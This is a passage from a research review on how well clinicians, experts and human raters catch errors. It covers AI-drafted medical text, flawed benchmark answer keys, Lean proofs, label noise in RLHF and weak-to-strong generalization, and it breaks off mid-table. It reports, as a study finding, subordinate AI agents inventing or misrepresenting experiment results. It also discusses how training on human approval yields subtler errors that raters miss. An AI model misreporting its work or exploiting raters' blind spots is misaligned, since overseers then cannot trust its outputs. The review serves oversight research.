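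But low use does not show that doctors are catching errors, because drafts can go unused for other reasons. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a 2025 study of 75 health professionals in New York, the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Doctors may also discard a draft because they dislike its tone or find it quicker to write two lines themselves, and so avoid any errors in it without noticing them. The errors that matter are in the drafts doctors use, which are probably the drafts that look most convincing.

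Careful review can also cancel out the benefit of having a draft. In one trial that Hu and colleagues describe, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. In *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Dartmouth reports that its researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, comparing AI replies with real ones. They concluded that editing the AI's replies may take longer than writing new ones. Doctors who adopted the tool to save time therefore have a reason to skim the drafts.

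Research on AI drafting tools rarely measures the errors that clinicians miss. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, which commonly reported message length and how much clinicians had edited the messages. Neither measure shows whether clinicians corrected a dangerous sentence or only polished the sentences around it.

### Doctors in training

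Trainees may gain the most from scribes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, cite an evaluation at five academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time. Resident physicians, who are still in training, saved 94 minutes.

Trainees may be the least able to review AI-drafted notes. Writing a note makes a trainee decide which facts matter and how they fit together, but a fluent draft makes it easy to accept choices already made. Raka and colleagues worry that trainees who begin by editing will never learn to reason through a case for themselves. Doctors may also lose skills they already have. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of colonoscopies after they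 had used AI routinely. That was a single before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

According to Raka and colleagues, no study has measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate, whether trainees catch the errors in drafts, or whether they still develop the reasoning that writing notes used to teach. The researchers also found no teaching on ambient scribes in the published curricula of the 25 American medical schools they examined.

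One proposal is to teach error detection through simulated visits, after which trainees would correct notes with planted errors. The exercises would start with one obvious type of error and progress to subtler ones. Instructors would record detection rates by error type and compare them with trainees' confidence. If instructors also included error-free notes to measure false alarms, the exercises could show how detection changes as errors become subtler.

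## Expert checking of research-level work and benchmark answers

Researchers could check a doctor's signed note against a recording of the visit, but when specialists judge work at the limits of their own field, usually nobody is better placed to check their verdicts, so their mistakes stay hidden until someone rechecks the work. Benchmarks, the sets of problems developers use to compare models, provide a good record of such rechecks. Experts write the problems and the answer key, other experts vet them, and developers then treat the key as the gold label.

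### Errors in expert-written answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them for the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, counting a solution as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many faulty tasks among those that models often failed. OpenAI then recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating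 signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. The research organisation FutureHouse compared its chemistry and biology answers with published literature, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and models recheck the whole exam.

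| Benchmark | What the auditors rechecked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 135 corrected, 12 removed |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 did not solve reliably | 82 faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged | 200 faulty (AI-assisted review) or 249 (engineers) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Chemistry and biology questions | About 29% wrong or misleading |
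| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are 59% of those audited, but this is a poor guide to the rate among the other 362, because the audit looked at failures and any model will tend to fail a task whose tests reject correct work. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution using another name failed. If all the unaudited tasks were sound, 16% of the set would be faulty. The true share is probably higher, because looking at failures cannot reveal tests that are too lenient.

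Lenient tests seem to be common in SWE-bench Pro. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. The best model's score also suggests that many faulty tasks let solutions through. The model failed only about 144 tasks and passed the other 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the AI-assisted review judged faulty. Some of these passes may have come from memorised solutions or lucky guesses. The filter looked at all 731 tasks, but neither review covered the 445 it did not flag, so the number of faulty tasks may be higher still.

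### Why hard questions attract wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection process that favoured questions with wrong answers. Contributors first tested each question on several leading models, and it went to expert reviewers only if the models failed. A model that answers correctly is still marked wrong if the contributor's answer is wrong.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them. If models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly and those questions are dropped, 190 remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also remain, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers then have to remove the faulty questions, but according to The Decoder, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Their failure to catch many errors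 is therefore weak evidence about what experts can do with enough time.

Zhai and colleagues' recheck was more thorough. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, models attempted each question up to eight times, and internal reviewers weighed the results. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable. The reviewers also recorded faults such as ambiguous wording and incorrect notation, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

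After the revision, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. This supports the corrections, but the comparison is not fully independent because reviewers had used models' answers to help choose and check the corrections. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions unresolved, more than a quarter of the exam, because they could not establish with confidence whether the question and answer were valid. Sometimes experts disagreed, or a decision required specialists the team did not have.

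### Errors that models helped to find

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors in FrontierMath. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* mentions known errors in 2% of the problems and uses 10% as a conservative estimate. Routine testing revealed some errors. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports faults in two problems for which versions of GPT-5.2 should have received credit. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a third faulty problem, a public example with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the question as worded.

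Epoch then used AI to help review the whole set. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. By the June release, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Models scored higher on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed similar.

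Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%), so known errors were not more common in the hardest problems. The people who wrote those problems may have taken more care, or the review may have missed more of the errors in them, and these counts are not enough to tell which.

Like the rechecks of summary labels, audits that rely on models can miss errors that the models share with the experts. Models trained on the textbooks and papers that the experts learned from may well have some of the same misconceptions.

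These audits also do not give the experts' detection rate. FrontierMath's reviewers let through 147 faulty problems, but their detection rate depends on how many others they stopped. If they saw 200 faulty problems, they caught 27% of them, and if they saw 1,000, they caught 85%. Even a known rate would describe how well experts vet each other's questions, which is a different task from checking a model's work.

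### Experts grading AI-written papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to grade AI agents' attempts at questions the researchers had spent months on. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a conference and scored them from 1 to 6.

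Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1. For one paper, an agent had looked for a way to tell when new data differ from the data a model can handle. After a few methods failed, it concluded that no method based on the model's internal workings would help, which the reviewer called "proof by example". The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied.

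AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. The agents could send drafts to another AI agent for review, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. But it listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The human reviewers did better partly because they could judge which faults mattered.

The study is good evidence that these two papers fell short, but it does not measure how reliably experts find flaws. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. The study included no sound paper to test for false alarms and no set of known flaws to test for misses. Kirgis and colleagues similarly note that the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper.

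A finished paper may also contain errors that a reader has little chance of finding. When Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs, they found five cases of subordinate agents inventing or misrepresenting results. The coordinating agent had caught all five before the final draft. If it had missed one, a reviewer who saw only the paper might have had no reason to doubt the result. NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to check every line, let alone rerun the experiments.

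Conference reviewers also disagree about which papers deserve acceptance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The two figures fit together if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers:

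| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 125 | 125 |
| First committee rejects | 125 | 625 |

In this example of 1,000 papers, the committees agree on 75% of decisions, but kappa is only 0.33. Some of the disagreement is about taste or importance, so the disagreement rate does not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

Acceptance is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers cheaply and report only the successes. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

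### What a computer can check in a proof

The annotators in *ProcessBench* often disagreed about where Olympiad solutions went wrong, even with reference solutions, although mathematical proofs seem easier to grade than papers because a proof is either valid or not. FrontierMath avoids grading proofs by having a program check the final answer, so a model can get full marks with a poor argument. The number theorist Ken Ono's review of GPT-5.2's solution to one of his problems was generally favourable, but Epoch AI mentions a reservation about the rigour of the written explanation.

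Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier steps. A proof of 100,000 lines takes longer to check than one of 100 lines, but length matters much less than it does for a human reader, who may get tired or skip a step that looks familiar.

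People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its author intended. For example, it is an open problem whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a short disproof that has no bearing on the open problem. Definitions can cause subtler mistakes. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 minus 5 is 0, which can change the meaning of a formula that looks right to a mathematician.

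The coding benchmarks had the same weakness. The hidden tests ran automatically and without error, but some did not match the task description.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Lean to test AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, proved or disproved two of the 68 statements (3%). Formal versions of 50 statements already existed. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the team had AI write the other 18, which are fairly simple and passed an initial review. The team says that it is not expert in Lean and that errors may remain.

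Even a few such errors could matter a great deal. If two of the 68 statements had a loophole like the one for the number 2, a system that found both could score 3% without solving any intended problem. There is no evidence that this happened. But systems are more likely to solve an accidentally easy statement than a true open problem, so experts should check the statements of solved problems with particular care.

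Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof hundreds of pages. The difference is smaller when the statement depends on many new definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Lean also allows authors to assume claims without proving them. Software can list these assumptions, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable. People also have to judge whether the result is new or important.

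On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check the argument itself in those manuscripts, while for manuscripts with a Lean proof they need to compare the formal theorem and its definitions with what the text claims. Reading 100 manuscripts without Lean proofs, at 20 hours each, would take one expert about a year of full-time work.

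## Random and systematic rater error, and what trained models learn from each

When developers use human verdicts as training labels, mistakes such as a mathematician's approval of a flawed manuscript can affect how a model handles other work. The harm depends on how many mistakes there are and whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### When labels flip at random

Suppose that raters choose between two answers and that, if nobody ever slipped, a share p of them would choose the better one. Each label then flips with probability e, whatever the answers say, because of a misclick or a lapse of attention. A label favours the better answer if the rater chose that answer and the label stayed the same, or if the rater chose the other answer and the label flipped. Therefore

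P(label favours the better answer) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If a fraction p of raters would choose the better answer and each label is flipped at random with probability e, the better answer's expected share of the labels is ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The better answer is therefore still expected to get most of the labels when p is above one half and e is below one half. Flips shrink its lead, and the number of labels needed to detect that lead grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

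| Labels flipped | Size of the lead compared with no flips | Labels needed compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

If 30% of labels are flipped, a true 60–40 preference appears as 54–46. Detecting it then takes 1,223 comparisons instead of 194, according to the formula for comparing two systems.

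Raters who approve or reject single outputs usually miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend the derivation to unequal rates like these. If an output has a probability w of being wrong, the chance that it gets a flag is

(detection rate − false alarm rate) × w + false alarm rate.

Outputs that are more likely to be wrong get more flags whenever the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate. But a model that predicts the more common label can still fail. Doctors editing AI-drafted replies, for example, missed about two thirds of the flawed ones. If they also flagged 10% of the correct ones, even a reply certain to be wrong would be flagged only about a third of the time, so the model would learn to approve every reply.

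The remedy is to move the model's cutoff from 50% to the midpoint between the detection and false alarm rates, here about 22%. This works even though the doctors miss most errors, as long as they are equally likely to miss each one.

Natarajan and colleagues also correct the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If each label has a 40% chance of being flipped, the corrected penalty is three times the penalty for the observed label minus twice the penalty for the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, this equals the penalty for the true label. The large multipliers make each label's contribution vary more, so the method needs a lot of data.

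On one artificial dataset, a standard classifier's accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 88.5% when 40% of the labels were flipped. Results were worse on small real datasets. On 270 heart-disease records, the corrected loss gave 83% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped, one point above the 56% from always predicting the more common class.

Image classifiers can tolerate far more noise if they have enough data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised 91% of the test digits. The random labels were spread evenly across the ten digits, so the correct label was still slightly more common than any other.

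Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty. The total number of labels, including the random ones, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23 times. The correct digit's lead shrank by a factor of 4.6, so the inverse-square rule predicts an increase of about 21 times, close to the observed 23.

Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong digits more common than others. The networks still did well until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the correct one. In all these experiments, the noise could depend on the true digit but not on the particular image. Human raters' mistakes depend more on the particular item, since they miss some errors much more often than others.

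### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. To test how such errors affect training, they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and generated preference labels with a chosen error rate. They trained a smaller language model on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

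When the error rate was below 30%, ten extra percentage points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against its earlier version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This is expected from the inverse-square rule, because the amount of training data was fixed while the amount needed grew increasingly fast with the error rate. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong.

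The experiment included three kinds of mistake: flips at a constant rate, flips that were more likely when two answers had similar scores, and random errors in the scores. They did about equal harm, and Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the error rate matters more than the type of error. But none of the three made the worse answer win because of something in its text, such as its length or a confident tone, so the conclusion applies only to mistakes that the model cannot predict.

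Reward models also seem to tolerate randomly flipped labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained four models on each of four public preference datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations kept over 90% of their best accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing is already 50% accurate. A reward model that falls from 70% to 55% keeps 79% of its accuracy but loses three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

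The flips also made the reward models less confident, with more predictions near 50%. The derivation predicts this too, because a flip rate of 30% lowers a preference probability of 90% to 66%.

The measured damage from flipped preference labels depends on which model is used for comparison, because a model can lose a lot of quality and still beat a much weaker one. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO-trained model beat Google's PaLM 2-L in 83% of comparisons when 10% of its labels had been flipped and in 80% when 30% had. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a DPO model trained on flipped labels with one trained on the original labels. The model trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% flips and 34.5% with 30%.

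The same study's own method weights labels by how reliable they seem. Its models won 53% to 55% of comparisons with the model trained on the original labels, even at the highest flip rate, possibly because the original labels also contained mistakes. The weighting may have helped for other reasons, though, and another reward model judged the comparisons rather than people.

### When most raters make the same mistake

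Raters flip some labels much more often than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each item x its own flip probability, ε_x. The derivation stays the same, but if ε_x is above one half, the factor 1 − 2ε_x is negative and the worse answer gets most of the labels. A model that predicts the labels perfectly will then rank the worse answer higher, and more labels will increase its confidence in that ranking.

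Majority votes show the same effect. The table gives the chance that a majority of independent raters is right. In the mixed batch, each rater is right 80% of the time on half the outputs and 40% on the other half.

| Raters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 62% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

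A single rater's average accuracy is 60% both in the mixed batch and when every output is equally easy. But adding raters barely helps in the mixed batch, and beyond a certain number it makes the majority vote less accurate. With 101 raters, the majority is right on nearly every easy output and wrong on nearly every hard one. A developer therefore cannot tell from average accuracy alone whether buying more labels will help.

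*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example of a shared mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Polling more of them would not have revealed the mistake. Physicists changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

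### How difficulty makes errors systematic

Raters miss errors in easy outputs mostly through lapses, which happen on different outputs for different raters. On a hard output, raters who lack the same knowledge miss the same error. For instance, all twelve experts in Dong and colleagues' study accepted the narrator's mistake about meiosis.

To see how this affects labels under the logistic model of detection, suppose that nine equally able raters have the gentler detection curve from the earlier example, with a slope of 1, and that their lapses are independent.

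| Ability minus difficulty | One rater flags the error | Majority of nine flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 74% | 94% |
| 0 | 54% | 60% |
| −1 | 34% | 16% |
| −2 | 20% | 2% |

As tasks get harder, each rater's detection rate declines gradually, but the detection rate of a majority vote drops sharply. A model that learns to predict the majority verdict would show the same sharp drop. Developers who test raters one at a time could therefore underestimate how suddenly their training labels will become unreliable.

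Lowering the cutoff helps only while raters flag wrong outputs more often than correct ones. If three flags out of nine were enough to reject an output, the group would catch 64% of the errors one level beyond its ability instead of 16%, and would reject about 5% of correct outputs. Changing the cutoff also doesn't help when raters choose between two answers and most of them prefer the wrong one.

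Models usually train on one label for each of many outputs, rather than several labels for one output, so they average labels across outputs they treat as similar. A model might therefore learn the right rule from flawed labels. Suppose raters reject short billing programs that ignore refunds but miss the same bug in long ones. The model could learn to reject every program that ignores refunds, or only those where a rater would notice the bug. Both rules fit the labels on short programs, but only the second fits the labels on long ones. The model might still learn the first rule if it already has a clear concept of a correct bill and does not train too long on the labels that contradict it.

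### Strong models trained on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and tested whether a strong model could learn a task properly from it, even though the weak model often got the task wrong.

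The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

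In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and that model, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of zero.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute varied by a factor of up to ten million.

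| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were closer |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the results were weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. The "correct" labels in this task were human preferences, so even a PGR of 100% would show only that the student could predict people's choices as well as a model trained directly on them. The student could still have learned any mistakes those people shared.

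On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues improved the results by adding a loss term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but the added term made smaller students slightly worse. On chess, they improved the results by using models of intermediate size, each supervising the next.

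Neither change solved reward modelling. First training the student to predict the conversation text, without seeing the preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required correct labels.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked instead of at the end would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points.

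Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of small models may be hard for large ones to reproduce. They tested how much this mattered by varying the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same.

In one set of experiments, a simple classifier (the student) learned to judge answers to science questions from a language model's internal representation of them. When its training labels came from a supervisor that used only part of that representation, the student had the information to reproduce the supervisor's judgments, and it was little more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels were equally inaccurate but the mistakes were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

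They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to copy. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's original accuracy. Training had averaged out the random mistakes and kept most of the systematic ones.

The pattern of errors mattered on other datasets too. Students learned the mistakes quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were on random questions.

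In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every question as a remark that the answer seemed correct or incorrect, so the student could predict the label just by repeating the remark. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to about 5% with the added confidence term.

These tests suggest that the main results may overstate how well human supervision would work. Language models learn from so much human writing that they may predict people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. A model trained on human labels has less need to learn what a bug is if it can predict when a reader will overlook one. The models' original training data also probably included material similar to many of the language tasks. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out with flawed labels.

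Training only on examples that supervisors can judge reliably avoids some wrong labels, but the model may not improve on harder examples. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. Large language models trained on easy examples from other datasets often did well on hard ones, so improvement may depend on how much the hard cases have in common with the easy ones.

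### Later work on weak supervision

Simulations in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) help explain why students can beat their supervisors and then lose the advantage. A student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples did about as well as its supervisor, while one trained on 2,000 eventually did better. With 20,000 examples, the student improved at first and then got worse as training continued. More labels helped the student find the right pattern, but too much training on them taught it the supervisor's mistakes.

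*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that when both the student model's original data and the supervisor's labels are biased, the student generally does not converge on the truth, however much data it gets, because a mixture of two biased sources is correct only if the biases cancel out.

Other researchers try to remove bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning when to trust a weak supervisor, cites earlier findings that students trained on weak labels still do worse than those trained on correct ones. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can badly disrupt learning when the new data differ from the supervisor's training data. Filtering by the supervisor's confidence would keep these labels.

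*DC-W2S* (2026) uses consensus among supervisors to select labels for models that check reasoning in biology. This filters out lapses well, because independent supervisors rarely make the same one, but it tends to keep labels based on shared misconceptions, because agreement makes them look especially reliable.

### Estimating each part of a mixture

Real rater error is partly random and partly systematic, so the optimistic and pessimistic derivations both describe extreme cases. Suppose that 90% of labels are wrong on the 20% of outputs that raters lack the knowledge to judge, and that 15% are wrong on the rest because of lapses. Overall, 30% of labels are wrong. A model that learned the majority verdict for every output would be wrong on only 20% of them, so it would be more accurate than its raters without having corrected any of their shared mistakes. A student model that outperforms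 its supervisor may likewise have averaged out the supervisor's lapses without gaining any knowledge the supervisor lacked.

When correct answers are available, combining several raters' votes gives a rough estimate of how much of their error is random and how much is systematic. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants working with a language model were right about three quarters of the time on both MMLU and QuALITY. If four people with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their combined vote should score about 85% or more on each task. The actual votes scored 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY.

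This suggests that participants' mistakes overlapped more on MMLU. One reason may be that they could check the model's claims only on QuALITY. The evidence is weak because few people took part and the votes were weighted by confidence. But it shows how averaging can improve labels more for one group than for another with similar individual accuracy.

Without correct answers, random and systematic error cannot be separated using labels alone. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the votes are consistent with A being better and 30% of raters being mistaken, or with B being better and 70% being mistaken. Asking raters to judge the same pair again can reveal lapses, but a rater with a misconception will usually repeat the mistake.

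Researchers therefore have to make assumptions. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory. In practice, it chooses one by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on examples left out of training. If the same raters labelled those examples, they will contain the same systematic mistakes as the training data, and a model that copies the mistakes will score better than one that avoids them.

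Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and how strongly the model prefers one answer. Training ignores the pair if the estimate is 50%, and can treat the label as reversed if the estimate is higher. The method can therefore correct some mistakes that most raters would make, if the estimates are right. But Xu, Ye and colleagues assume that noise usually comes from outside influences, such as distraction, rather than from errors in people's own judgement. That assumption does not fit raters who confidently prefer a wrong answer because they do not know the subject.

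Researchers can test such estimates by deliberately flipping some labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset and estimated the chance that each label was wrong. The estimates averaged 47% for flipped labels and 20% for the others. Given one flipped label and one unflipped label, the method would identify the flipped one about 73% of the time. This shows that the method can find many random flips, but is little evidence of how well it finds mistakes that follow a pattern.

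A separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the dataset's original labels, and the method tended to give those labels higher estimates. Some of those labels are probably human mistakes, but in other cases the reward model may be wrong. It may also share some of the raters' misconceptions.

*SIMIT* (2026) trains image-and-text models on examples they generate themselves, and measures whether the labels are wrong on the same examples as the model. Suppose that a model and its labels are each wrong on 20% of examples. If their mistakes are independent, the labels are right on 80% of the examples that the model gets wrong, so training can correct many of its mistakes. If the model and labels are wrong on the same examples, training only reinforces the model's mistakes. Researchers could use the same measure for human labels, but they would need the correct answers to calculate it.

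Researchers can estimate how often the majority of raters is wrong from a random sample of outputs, without correct answers for the whole dataset. If the true rate is around 20%, a sample of about 250 is enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. But someone has to judge the sample more reliably than the raters did. If the experts who check it share the raters' misconceptions, the estimate will be too low, however many outputs they check.

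## Training on human approval and the limit it sets

After a model is trained on raters' labels, the same raters may have to judge its new outputs, which contain different errors. They can then catch a smaller share of the errors even if they are as skilled and careful as before.

### How selection lowers detection

Suppose a model produces 40 wrong outputs, 30 with obvious errors and 10 with subtle ones. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which is 27 + 1 = 28 errors, or a detection rate of 70%. The developer removes those 28 outputs, leaving 3 with obvious errors and 9 with subtle ones. Equally able raters then review the remaining 12. On average, they catch 2.7 of the obvious errors and 0.9 of the subtle ones, a detection rate of 30%.

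After training on human approval, the model makes fewer errors, but they are harder to see. A developer who saw the detection rate fall from 70% to 30% might blame the raters, even though their ability to spot each kind of error has not changed.

Training replaces bad outputs rather than just removing them. Suppose the model also produced 60 correct outputs, raters approved all of them, and the trained model produces each kind of output in proportion to the number approved. Its next 100 outputs would include about 83 correct ones, 4 obvious errors and 12 or 13 subtle errors. Total errors would fall from 40 to about 17, but subtle errors would become more common.

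Automatic checkers show a similar drop. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors such checkers make when developers use them to reward models. One checker, working without a reference answer, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The checker itself did not change, and the drop came from the stronger model rather than from training against the checker.

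### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained two models with about seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. For each question about a story in QuALITY, one model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote Python solutions to programming problems from the APPS collection.

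The QuALITY model went through RLHF twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about stories like those in QuALITY, and the general one on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a rater's verdict, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two raters' verdicts.

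For each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 QuALITY raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could read the story. The 10 programming raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Both groups were probably better than typical raters, because the researchers had removed people who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything.

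| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted | Raters' overall error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | +6.0 points |
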